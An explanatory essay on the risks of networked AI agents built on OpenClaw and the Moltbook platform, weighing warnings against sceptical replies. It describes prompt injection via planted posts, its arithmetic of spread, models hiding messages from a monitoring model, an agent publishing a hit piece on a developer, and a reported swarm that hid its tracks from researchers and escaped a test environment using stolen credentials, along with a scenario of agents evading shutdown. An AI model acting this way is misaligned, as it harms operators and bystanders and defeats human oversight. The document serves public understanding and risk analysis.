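# AI agents with real-world tools on networks without human oversight: the risks, and the case for agents that coordinate

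## What agents, tools and agent networks are

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model chooses and takes actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions. It acts through tools, which are anything that lets it affect things outside its own text, such as a shell (where programmers type commands to a computer), an email account, a browser or a payment account. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it access to tools.

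Since late 2025, free software has let hobbyists run such agents on their own computers, and since January 2026 a public website, Moltbook, has let the agents post to one another. Often no person is watching. Some experts warn that many such agents together could cause harm that none would cause alone. Others answer that the famous experiments stayed within bounds, that people were behind much of what looked alarming, and that the research was worth having. A third group wants developers to build agents that coordinate on purpose. Much of the disagreement depends on mechanical details, such as what makes an agent act without being asked, which are easiest to see in a single agent.

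### From chatbot to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. In a chatbot, a person reads that text and decides what to do about it. To make an agent, a developer wraps the model in a second program, often called a harness. The harness sends the model the goal, a description of the available tools and some notes from earlier sessions. The model's output may include a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which produces its next request. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or something stops it.

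Most agents on Moltbook run on a harness called OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger wrote. Willison (2026) gives an example of the loop in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. An OpenClaw agent received a voice message, converted the recording to another audio format and found an API key for OpenAI's services (a string of characters that identifies a customer's account). It then used the key to have OpenAI's speech model transcribe the message. Steinberger had not programmed these steps, and the agent had no instructions to find or use the key. Fortune (2026) reports that such moments kept him working on the project.

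None of this changes the underlying model. Only a set of text files carries over from one session to the next. The DeepLearning.AI article *Agents Unleashed* lists five: files describing the user, the agent's identity and its tools, a schedule, and SOUL.md, which contains the rules for the agent's behaviour. Both the user and the agent can edit them. In an interview in Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it's worrying experts*, Michael Riegler, a security researcher at Simula Research Laboratory in Oslo, compares this to reading a diary, since the agent does a task, forgets it, and later consults its notes.

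When a model has access to tools, its mistakes in text can become harmful actions. If a chatbot gets a file name wrong, the reader may catch the error. But an agent with a shell can put the same wrong name in a delete command, and the harness will delete the wrong file before anyone has read the command. A sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems, limits the damage. Some OpenClaw users bought a separate computer to serve as a rough sandbox, but Willison points out that they then connected it to their private email.

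Agents are also vulnerable because the operator's request, a web page and a stranger's email all reach the model as text, and nothing reliably separates the commands from the material to be processed. Prompt injection is text in something an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. Willison judged in January 2026 that newer models were better at refusing malicious instructions but very far from guaranteed safe. He calls the combination that makes prompt injection dangerous the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A hostile message can make an agent with all three post its operator's secrets somewhere public.

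### How an agent joins Moltbook

An agent network is any shared channel through which agents read and answer one another. Agents may improvise one, though the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, raised questions about this possibility. An agent platform is a channel that an organisation runs as a service for agents to meet, trade or exchange code. Moltbook is the best-known example. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes it as a forum with topical sections ("submolts") where agents post, comment, mention one another and vote. The agents write in ordinary language. More formal networks use an agent-to-agent protocol, a published standard by which agents from different makers identify themselves, pass tasks and return results.

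Before an agent joins Moltbook, its operator installs OpenClaw on a personal machine, connects it to a language model, and links it to a messaging app to give it instructions (Binns, 2026, *OpenClaw and Moltbook*). IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a Singapore government case study, lists typical uses such as drafting emails, coordinating schedules and answering customers' enquiries. These uses all require access to the user's data, and the security company Palo Alto Networks, quoted in Ma's *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (2026), says that to work as designed, the agent needs the user's passwords, API keys, browser history and cookies, and every file and folder on the system.

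The operator then sends the agent one message with a link to Moltbook's skill file and a request to follow it. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to gain an ability. OpenClaw users share thousands of them on a marketplace called ClawHub. In the Moltbook skill, which Willison went through in detail, the first commands download four files into a folder on the operator's machine. Later commands register an account, which gives the agent a key that identifies it to the site. Others show how to read and write posts and open new submolts. The agent sends its operator a claim link, and the operator posts a tweet to prove ownership, which is the only other step a person has to take to sign up.

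The agent returns to Moltbook because of its heartbeat, a timer that makes it check a source and act on what it finds without being asked. OpenClaw's documentation sets the default interval at 30 minutes, or an hour for users who connect through certain Anthropic logins. At each beat the agent works through a checklist. The Moltbook skill adds an entry to it: if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, fetch a file of instructions from moltbook.com, follow it, and note the time. The agent therefore visits the site up to six times a day, and posts there by strangers' agents enter the same stream of text as its operator's requests.

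The agent fetches these instructions from Moltbook's server, so whoever controls the server can change them, and every agent on this schedule could pick up the new version within hours. Willison said he hoped the owner would never abuse this and that nobody would break in. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found an exposed key to the site's entire database, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network*.

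### Approval, watching and stopping

Human oversight can mean that people approve an agent's actions beforehand, watch them as they happen, or are able to stop them. An operator can have one of these without the others. OpenClaw's default settings are a fair guide to the oversight a typical user had in early 2026, though they don't show how many people changed them.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), a documentation page from January, covers commands that a sandboxed agent tries to run on the real machine. A command had to satisfy a general policy and an allowlist of permitted commands, and the user's consent was an optional extra condition. If the rules called for consent and the app that asks for it was unavailable, the default was to refuse. This design is cautious, but it works poorly with a heartbeat, because an agent that must ask before each command gets little done while its operator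 is asleep. An operator who wants work done overnight therefore has a reason to permit whole classes of command in advance.

Operators had to make an effort to see what their agents were doing. Anyone could read Moltbook, whose front page welcomed human observers, but its public feed did not show what an agent did on its operator's own machine. The heartbeat did not necessarily produce a report either. A later version of OpenClaw's documentation lists "none" as the default destination for heartbeat messages, so operators who want to receive them have to choose where they go. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, told NBC News "I have no idea what he's doing" about the agent he had assigned to run the site.

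An individual OpenClaw user's surest form of oversight was the ability to stop the agent, because it ran on hardware the user controlled. The user could end the program, switch off the machine or cancel the key that connected the agent to its model. But people stop an agent only when they notice something is wrong, and shutting it down does not undo an email or payment it has already sent. Users also cannot stop other people's agents this way.

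Version 2.0 of OpenClaw, released on 30 August 2026, offers better safeguards, but its sandbox is still off unless the user turns it on. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) lists approval controls, stronger sandboxing, permissions based on a user's role, and auditing, which keeps a record that someone can inspect.

### Accident, attack and agents acting together

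Agents can cause accidental harm that no person wanted. In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, discovered that his OpenClaw agent had made him a profile on an experimental dating site for agents and was screening possible matches. Luo had told the agent to explore what it could do and to connect to sites such as Moltbook. He had not asked it to look for dates, and he said the profile did not reflect him. A related kind of accident, reward hacking, starts in training or testing. The agent obtains the score or reward for a task in a way its designers did not intend, and if it has real tools, it may damage something else in the process. Willison (2026) noted another case that February, in which an agent publicly attacked a developer's reputation to press for the approval of its code. Whether that counts as an accident depends on what the agent's operator had told it to do.

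In an attack, a person deliberately uses an agent to cause harm. Permiso, a security company whose findings SecurityWeek reports, identified Moltbook agents whose operators had instructed them to carry out prompt injection on other agents. In some messages they told the recipients to delete their own accounts, and in others they promoted cryptocurrency schemes. Permiso and another firm, Koi, also found skills on ClawHub that installed malware or stole data. Riegler's team found a post that appeared to contain only a friendly greeting but had a hidden request beneath it for an upvote from any agent that read it. Palo Alto Networks warned that attackers could also exploit an agent's memory by feeding it harmless-looking fragments, which the agent would store in its files and later assemble into a working set of instructions.

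The remaining possibility is harm that many agents cause by acting alike or together, but that no single agent's act would have caused. This is called coordinated disorder. A swarm is a large group of agents that work at the same time and affect one another, with or without a leader. If ten thousand agents read the same rumour about a bank and each moves its operator's savings, they cause a bank run, even though each transfer is lawful and perhaps even prudent. No attacker is needed, and an inspector who examined any one agent would find nothing wrong. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had this sort of harm in mind when he wrote that the second-order effects of such networks are hard to anticipate, although he expected a security mess sooner than a coordinated uprising. Li and colleagues found, however, that agents on Moltbook barely adapted to one another.

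These cases can look identical from the outside. Riegler observes that an operator can tell an agent to go to Moltbook and found a church, and a visitor will then see an AI that has founded a church. He also looked into Molt Bunker, which promised agents a way to copy themselves beyond the reach of human deletion. He concluded that this apparent escape plan was probably a scam by people hoping to collect cryptocurrency from gullible agents. The distinction matters because the cases need different remedies. Narrower access helps against accidents, and ordinary security work helps against attackers, but a harm that exists only at the level of the group requires someone who can observe the whole group.

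### From a hobby project to a mass product

Steinberger published the first version of his software on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It later became Clawdbot, then Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and finally OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January. Two days later, its front page showed 32,912 agents. Karpathy put the number at 150,000 by that night, and in February Li and colleagues put it at about 2.6 million.

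On 15 February Steinberger, who had also heard personally from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, announced that he was joining OpenAI. A non-profit foundation was to take over OpenClaw. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division. That month the Chinese government restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks.

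Both projects are still running. Moltbook, under Meta, listed almost 2.9 million registered agents in June 2026, of which it had verified about 207,000 as belonging to a person. A registered agent is not necessarily active. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) counted roughly 185,000 active agents, which had produced over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Public excitement about OpenClaw peaked in March and has cooled a good deal since, according to Franzen, while its developers have turned their attention to companies. *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation* (Watt, 2026) announced backing from the business software firm in September, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) describes a further release with full backups and a way to find installed skills.

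By then other products had brought the idea to many more people. According to CNA's October report *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. That is nearly 600 times the 17,000 people whom Wiz found behind Moltbook's agents. OpenAI launched its own personal agents, Dots, in September for customers on its more expensive plans, and opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month on 2 December. According to Fortune's December report *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects, and can do so without being asked.

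## The warning: tool-using agents that no one watches could cause disorder together

Muse and Dots have given millions of people agents with access to email and payments. Concern about what such agents could do to one another predates both products. In October 2024, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield warned of economic havoc in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long technical survey of how groups of agents can fail, followed four months later. Both came out before OpenClaw existed, so neither is a reaction to Moltbook.

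### The argument in steps

People who give the warning seldom write it out as a chain of reasoning, but most versions come down to this:

1. Tools give agents effects outside their own text.
2. A shared channel makes each agent's behaviour depend on what other agents do.
3. Messages pass between agents faster than people respond.
4. No one is in a position to stop the whole group.
5. So a small fault or attack can become a large one.

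Steps 1 to 4 are empirical premises for the conclusion in step 5, and the evidence for them is uneven. Nobody disputes that agents can affect the world through tools. It is less certain that a shared channel makes agents depend on one another, because an agent can read a post and act no differently. Li and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook barely adapted to one another. Response speed varies by network. Trading programs respond to each other in fractions of a second, whereas an OpenClaw agent on the standard Moltbook schedule checks the site every four hours, which gives a person who is watching time to step in.

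Whether anyone could stop the group depends on who runs it. A company can switch off the agents on its own servers. Moltbook's owner can close the site, but the agents would keep running on their operators' machines, with whatever instructions they had already picked up. Someone also has to notice the problem, and Tom Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. He would outlaw large swarms.

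Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not yet follow, because many errors pass from one agent to another and then stop spreading. A small fault becomes a large one by spreading only if each agent it reaches passes it to more than one other agent on average.

### When a message spreads and when it dies

Suppose someone plants a post that tells any agent reading it to do something harmful and then repost the message. If twenty agents read each post and 3% of them obey, each affected agent produces 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 further cases on average. Those lead to 0.36 more, and so on, so the spread stops without intervention after reaching an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 agents, including the first.

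At 8%, each case leads to 1.6 more. If agents check the feed every half hour, the tenth round comes after five hours and adds about 110 agents (1.6¹⁰), bringing the total to roughly 290. Five hours later, the total is past 32,000, and the operator could have been asleep the whole time. The tipping point in this example is 5%, where each case leads to exactly one more.

These calculations assume that every post reaches 20 agents that have not seen the message, each reader has the same chance of obeying regardless of what the others do, each affected agent reposts once, and nobody deletes anything. Several of these assumptions overstate the danger. Moltbook had roughly 185,000 active agents by Garcia and colleagues' count, so a fast-spreading message would increasingly reach agents that had already seen it, and moderators can remove posts. On the four-hour schedule, the tenth round would come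 after 40 hours instead of five.

Other assumptions understate the danger. A post at the top of a popular feed may have far more than 20 readers, and with 200 the tipping point falls to 0.5%. Transformer's *Moltbook isn't an AI zoo. It's an unsecured AI biolab* quotes Palo Alto Networks' description of persistent memory as "an accelerant", and the arithmetic supports this. If an agent stores the instruction and reposts it three times, each time to 20 new readers, the otherwise harmless 3% rate produces 1.8 new cases per agent, and the instruction spreads.

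The results are also only averages. Even at 8%, about a third of chains would die out by chance in the early rounds, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a network is safe. The assumption that readers decide independently is doubtful when many of them run on the same model. A wording that works on one copy will probably work on most of the others, so at an average rate of 8%, most posts might not spread at all while an occasional one reaches nearly every reader.

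The result therefore depends heavily on how often agents obey strangers' messages, which researchers have since measured in several settings. Axios' *The autonomous world is arriving. No one is ready* reported that injection attacks on OpenClaw succeeded 70% of the time in an early test by the company ZeroLeaks. But a post in a busy feed may succeed much less often than an attack in a security test, because it competes with everything else an agent reads.

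### How trouble grows

Researchers have built instructions that spread from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a single doctored image spread a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training) through routine exchanges in a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed to reach every agent grew with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, a thousand agents take about ten steps and a million take about twenty. Lee and Tiwari got a similar result with plain text, which each compromised agent automatically forwarded to others.

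Self-copying programs have caused this kind of disorder since the early internet. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, describes the worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released on 2 November 1988. Within a day it infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, and many of them failed under the load. Morris had to program the worm with ways to break into computers, but an instruction planted for an AI agent doesn't have to specify a method, because an agent that obeys it can look for its own way in.

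Errors can spread without an attacker. Hammond and colleagues took 100 BuzzFeed news articles, had one model write ten factual questions about each, and had a second model rewrite the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers. After each rewrite, they tested whether the second model could still answer the questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The second model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and current models would presumably make fewer errors. But each rewrite still builds on the mistakes of the one before, and an agent that reads only the latest version cannot recover what was lost.

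Copies of one model can also fail together without communicating. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies do it, and Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power a large share of all agents. Agents with different names, owners and jobs may then have the same blind spot. Someone who monitored only the messages between agents would miss this kind of failure. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) cites a precedent from ordinary software. In 2024 a cybersecurity firm sent out a faulty update, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, small businesses and government offices around the world. A bad model update might be harder to notice, because every agent could keep running while making the same small errors.

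In a feedback loop, agents react to one another's reactions. Hammond and colleagues mention two simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept adjusting to each other in 2011 until both priced a biology textbook at $24 million, which nobody paid. The more serious case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the same period a day earlier. Researchers later concluded that high-speed trading programs made the crash worse but did not cause it.

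The flash crash is the best real example of what the warning describes. The trading programs had real effects, depended on one another and acted faster than people could. But the warning leaves out that the market had a way to pause trading and used it. It is unclear who would call a similar pause for agents on thousands of private computers.

Finally, agents may cooperate when people need them not to. After German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude. Collusion can arise without a developer intending it, because a program that adjusts its prices to maximise profit can learn to avoid price wars.

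Language models could collude by hiding messages in ordinary text. Motwani and colleagues asked one model to pass a hidden message to another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The researchers had told the models to do this, so the result measures their ability to collude, not their inclination. That ability matters for safety because many plans for controlling AI have one model inspect another's work, and those plans fail if the two models collude.

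### Too little cooperation and too much

Hammond and colleagues describe three kinds of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They differ in whether the agents' goals match and whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal and still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Two untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31. Each model had learned a good rule, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

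In conflict, agents have different but overlapping goals and reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models by having groups of agents share a lake full of fish, a pasture or a limited allowance for pollution. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

Collusion is the opposite problem, because the agents work together well but harm someone else. Better communication would prevent most miscoordination, since the two drivers only need to agree on a side of the road, but it would also help agents collude. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models improve, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse.

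An agent that falls for a planted post does not fit any of these categories, because the problem is a weakness in the agent, not its goals. Hammond and colleagues cover such cases separately, under network effects and security. Their survey lists what could go wrong but does not estimate how likely any of it is. They acknowledge leaving out almost all the benefits of agents working together.

### When good behaviour does not pay

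In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Ben Bariach and Harry Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning of whales ahead. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and come home with full holds. Bariach and Law ask how many captains will turn back next time. They argue that agents will soon face the same choice with no harbourmaster, fines or reputations to keep them in line. They call this a digital state of nature, after Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government.

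They use "unruly swarms" to mean populations of agents whose interactions produce unpredictable behaviour even when each agent has been made safe on its own. They argue that individual safety is not enough, because well-behaved agents do not necessarily behave well as a group and no real network will contain only well-behaved agents. They accept that safer agents make for a safer network, but object that developers put most of their effort into individual agents and far too little into the conditions under which agents interact.

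The fishing story holds only if cheating benefits the cheater and goes unpunished, and an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes suggests that the outcome also depends on the model. Agents played a game in which each could help others by giving something up, and later generations inherited the strategies that had done well. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. GPT-4 groups began at about 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. So selection for success does not always eliminate good behaviour. But every group consisted of copies of one model, while Bariach and Law worry about groups like the ten boats, which have different captains.

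### Warnings about present harm

Most of the early warnings about Moltbook concerned computer security. On 30 January 2026, two days after the site opened, Willison called OpenClaw his "current pick for most likely to result in a Challenger disaster" because of the risk of prompt injection, not because he expected agents to revolt. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after NASA kept flying shuttles with a fault its engineers knew about. When agents on Moltbook posted about whether they were conscious, he told *The New York Times* that most of it was "complete slop" from models acting out for one another the science fiction they had learned from.

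The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *OpenClaw (a.k.a. Moltbot) is everywhere all at once*, called OpenClaw a disaster waiting to happen. Roytburg (2026) reported on 2 February, in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, that Marcus also called it "a weaponized aerosol". In a later version of his essay, Marcus told readers not to use OpenClaw at all, and not to type a password on a friend's machine that had it installed. He named the danger CTD, for chatbot-transmitted disease. The technical reason, which the security researcher Nathan Hamiel gave him, is that these agents act as the user and operate above the protections an operating system places between programs, so those protections do not contain them.

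Wiz had meanwhile shown that the danger was practical when its researchers confirmed that an outsider could alter live posts on Moltbook. An attacker with that access could put instructions straight into posts that many agents were about to read, without needing a message that spreads from agent to agent. Moltbook fixed the flaw quickly after Wiz reported it. Andrej Karpathy, who had been thrilled by the site, said he had tried the system only in an isolated environment and "even then I was scared".

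Joel Finkelstein of the Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how ideas and behaviour spread online, described a different problem to Axios. He said people can plant a behaviour through their agents, let it spread by itself and then blame the system. If he is right, accidents will be hardest to tell from attacks when many agents take part.

Marcus had also co-written a warning about politics, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which *Science* published a week before Moltbook opened. It describes swarms that a person directs from the start. Older networks of fake accounts repeated one script, but Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to maintain thousands of distinct personas that learn from people's responses and adjust their stories accordingly. A moderator who looked at only one persona might mistake it for a real citizen.

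These warnings depend only on agents acting on what they read and people being careless or malicious, not on agents wanting anything. That makes them fairly easy to check, and the case for the security warnings was strong within days.

### Warnings about losing control

By September 2026, people were discussing agents they might be unable to stop, because of an attack on Hugging Face that July. According to *What is an "AI swarm"* (CBS News, 2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents divided up the work and hid their tracks from human researchers. In an essay that September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that a swarm capable of taking over the entire internet could be only six to twelve months away, and he called for the industry to slow down. Such a takeover could bring attacks on electrical grids, water systems, transport and banks, according to ABC News.

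Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technology, told the Associated Press how developers might lose control of an agent. An agent that was bending the rules to reach its goal could arrange to run on another company's hardware, either by paying for the service itself or by using a service that other people were paying for without their knowledge. Its developer could then no longer switch it off, and it could spread by breaking into more machines or acquiring money such as Bitcoin. The institute discussed the subject again on 13 November in a podcast episode with the physicist Max Tegmark, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control*.

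This is a bolder claim than the one about Moltbook, and it changes the fourth premise of the argument. In the security warnings, no one can stop the whole group because the agents belong to thousands of different people, whereas in Aguirre's story the agents have put themselves out of reach. The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to the first half of that story, since the agents got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers. The second half requires much more, because an agent would have to stay on someone else's hardware for weeks or months, with the bills paid and nobody checking what was running there.

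## The sceptical view: contained experiments, largely run by people, useful for research

Sceptics reply that people told the agents what to do, that the agents were imitating science fiction, that careful users kept them in sandboxes, and that watching them was useful research. These claims often appear together, as if evidence for one supported the rest. But proof that a person wrote every prompt on Moltbook would not show what the agents could reach on their operators' machines. The first and last claims also conflict, because the more people steered the agents, the less anyone could learn about agents by watching them.

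### People prompted the agents

Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, recommends an MIT Technology Review article that calls the agents' posts "more puppetry than autonomy". The article quotes Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a firm that builds agents for businesses, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

There is good evidence that people were behind the most famous Moltbook posts. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, reports that a researcher looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led back to people marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. According to Quartz, a Wired reporter joined the site by posing as an agent, with ChatGPT's help. Of everything the reporter tried, an earnest post about an AI's fear of death drew the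 most engaged replies. The computer scientist Cohney (2026), in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, suspects that people also did much to shape the agents' religion, because of its structure and how widely it spread.

The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 went too far in declaring that "Everything about Moltbook is hype". Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* lists several fakes but argues that software probably wrote much of the site, given the volume of posts. *Welcome to Moltbook* quotes a user who asked a copy of Claude to take part and found its comments much like the others on the site. For Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, posted on 2 February, Scott Alexander searched Twitter for the prompts people had used and found only four examples, most of them some version of "be crazy" or "go viral". A prompt like that explains the tone of a post, but the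 agent still chooses the content.

Greyling's statement is true of the set-up, since a person installs the skill and writes the prompt. But it is misleading about what follows, because the heartbeat brings the agent back every few hours and nobody needs to direct individual posts.

An agent's access can also do harm when a person is prompting it. An account called samaltman commented on hundreds of posts to try to get other agents to turn themselves off. Its operator said the agent had started doing this by itself, which Alexander did not believe. An agent that obeyed would have turned itself off either way. One analysis that Kahn cites found hidden prompt injections in 2.6% of Moltbook posts, so an agent that read 40 posts would come across about one on average. Even if people planted all of them, making them attacks rather than accidents, the operator's passwords would be no safer.

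### Imitation, and a test for when it becomes real

Kahn also explains why agents might ask for a private channel without planning to use it. Using Moltbook did not change the models behind the agents, so they could not have learned there that secrecy was useful. But they had been trained on the science fiction that Willison blamed for the talk of consciousness, and on Reddit, where people constantly ask to move a conversation to private messages. Such a model is therefore likely to ask for privacy on a forum for bots. Once one agent has posted about robot consciousness, every agent that replies has that post in its input and writes more of the same.

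This explains the words but not whether they lead to anything. To find out, Alexander proposed asking whether a post has real causes and real effects, which avoids the question of whether the agents mean what they write. Suppose an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site. Is it really working on one, and is it more likely to complain when the project has many bugs? If its operator later lets it choose between a cryptocurrency site and an online shop, does it choose the shop?

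His best example concerns the religions. If one of them forbids tool calls on the Sabbath, the test is whether its followers stop making tool calls that day, including in their ordinary work. If they did, a programmer who had sent an agent to Moltbook as a joke would have a project delayed one day a week. An operator could check this with a dated log of the agent's commands, which makes it a far better test than reading the posts for signs of sincerity.

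Alexander compares the agents to a man who plays a barbarian warlord at a Renaissance fair. If the man plays the part so well that he gathers a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor, nobody will care that he was only acting.

A few things on Moltbook met the standard in a small way. One agent, whose operator used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, wrote about other subjects from an Islamic point of view, so its daily work affected its posts. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* notes that this might last only until the agent's context changed. Another agent picked up a distinction between sincerity and showing off from that agent and then brought it up everywhere, probably because a messaging app kept the idea in its prompt. At least one agent seems to have earned a dollar in cryptocurrency by reviewing a product. By contrast, one agent thanked a fellow user for a new way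 of working and wrote that it "used to spend weeks" debating software design, although no agent of that kind had existed for more than a few weeks or could think about one problem for that long.

Alexander concluded that Moltbook, as it stood over one weekend in early 2026, was "not too real yet". Agents founded things and then abandoned them. He put this down to the limits of Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, which had a 50% chance of completing a programming task that takes a person about four hours. Four hours is enough to write a manifesto for a religion but not to build a following. He expected his verdict to go out of date, because he thought this limit would double every five months, reaching about sixteen hours by December 2026.

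The larger weakness of the imitation argument is that an agent with shell access can do the same damage, such as deleting files, whether it is really plotting or only imitating a machine that plots. Kahn accepts this, and writes that the difference "may become somewhat moot".

### The Facebook bots of 2017

Sceptics' favourite precedent is a 2017 experiment in which researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained pairs of chatbots to negotiate over how to divide books, hats and balls. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), the paper on the work, describes how the models first learned to imitate human bargaining from a large collection of negotiations between people. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the models practised negotiating and training strengthened whatever behaviour earned them better deals.

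The practice partner was a second model. When the researchers let both change during practice, the models drifted away from English because the scoring didn't reward them for using it. For example, "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The researchers fixed this by freezing the second model, so that one side of every conversation kept imitating people. Facebook openly described both the drift and the fix in *Deal or no deal*, a post on its engineering blog.

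The press picked up the story at the end of July. The Telegraph reported that Facebook had shut down robots after they invented their own language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) gives other examples, including The Sun's "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian broadcaster's "artificial intelligence emergency". The Hindu ran a news agency's version on 1 August, and its readers' editor later wrote a column about the mistake. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, had attacked the coverage on 31 July, according to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017).

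The error started because the researchers did make the systems stop creating a language. A Facebook spokesperson told eWEEK, in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, that they did this because it was not what they had set out to study. They wanted bots that could negotiate with people. Nobody panicked, and the research continued.

Batra told Kahn that Moltbook felt like "that same movie", with people again reading intentions into behaviour that had a mechanical explanation. Reports of the 2017 experiment were probably in the Moltbook models' training data, so the agents may have been imitating the earlier panic.

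The 2017 episode, though, is a better reason to doubt headlines than to dismiss the risk. The bots' shorthand was real by Alexander's standard, since it carried meaning and affected who got the hats, but the bots could only divide up imaginary objects. The Moltbook agents had tools, although the talk of secret languages there was mostly empty. Batra himself would not install OpenClaw on any device with sensitive data and called it "a security nightmare". He also thought that agents that keep learning as they work together might well develop private ways of communicating.

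### Sandboxes and approved posts

Some operators took precautions. Eve Washington, who sent an agent to Moltbook for *The New York Times*, ran it on a separate MacBook to keep it away from personal data and approved every post before it went up. If every operator had done the same, most of the security risks people warned about on Moltbook would have been minor.

But many didn't. Cohney writes that many people who want to get anything done turn off the permission prompts, which the industry calls YOLO mode ("you only live once"). Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack that began with a prompt injection against a coding assistant called Cline and ended with OpenClaw installed, with full system access, on thousands of machines whose owners had never agreed to run an agent. A careful operator protects one machine and slightly lowers the share of agents that will obey a planted message,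 but the message can still spread through agents that are run carelessly.

The agent that attacked a software developer's reputation in February is a harder case for the sceptic, because its operator had sandboxed it. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the developer's own account, reports that the operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The agent, MJ Rathbun, was supposed to contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

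That sandbox protected the operator but not the developer, because an agent that contributes to public projects needs a way to publish, and MJ Rathbun used it to publish the attack. Any agent that can post in public without approval could do the same, however well its operator has isolated the machine. Agents have also escaped from test environments that laboratories meant to keep closed, so a claim that an agent was in a sandbox should prompt an inquiry.

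### Does "rogue" describe what happened?

After the attack on Hugging Face, sceptics turned their attention from Moltbook to the word "rogue". In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, published by Techdirt on 9 September 2026, the journalist Glyn Moody calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures more important issues. It implies that the agents had thrown off someone's authority, whereas sceptics describe them as software carrying on with a task within whatever limits people had set.

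Higgins (2026) argues in *There are no “rogue” AI agents* that calling OpenAI's agents rogue excuses the company. The agents had got into outside databases after failing at their assigned tasks, which Higgins argues was unexpected but not something anyone had restricted them from doing. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) adds that, in one such test, OpenAI had switched off the normal safeguards, supplied the tools and set the goal of passing.

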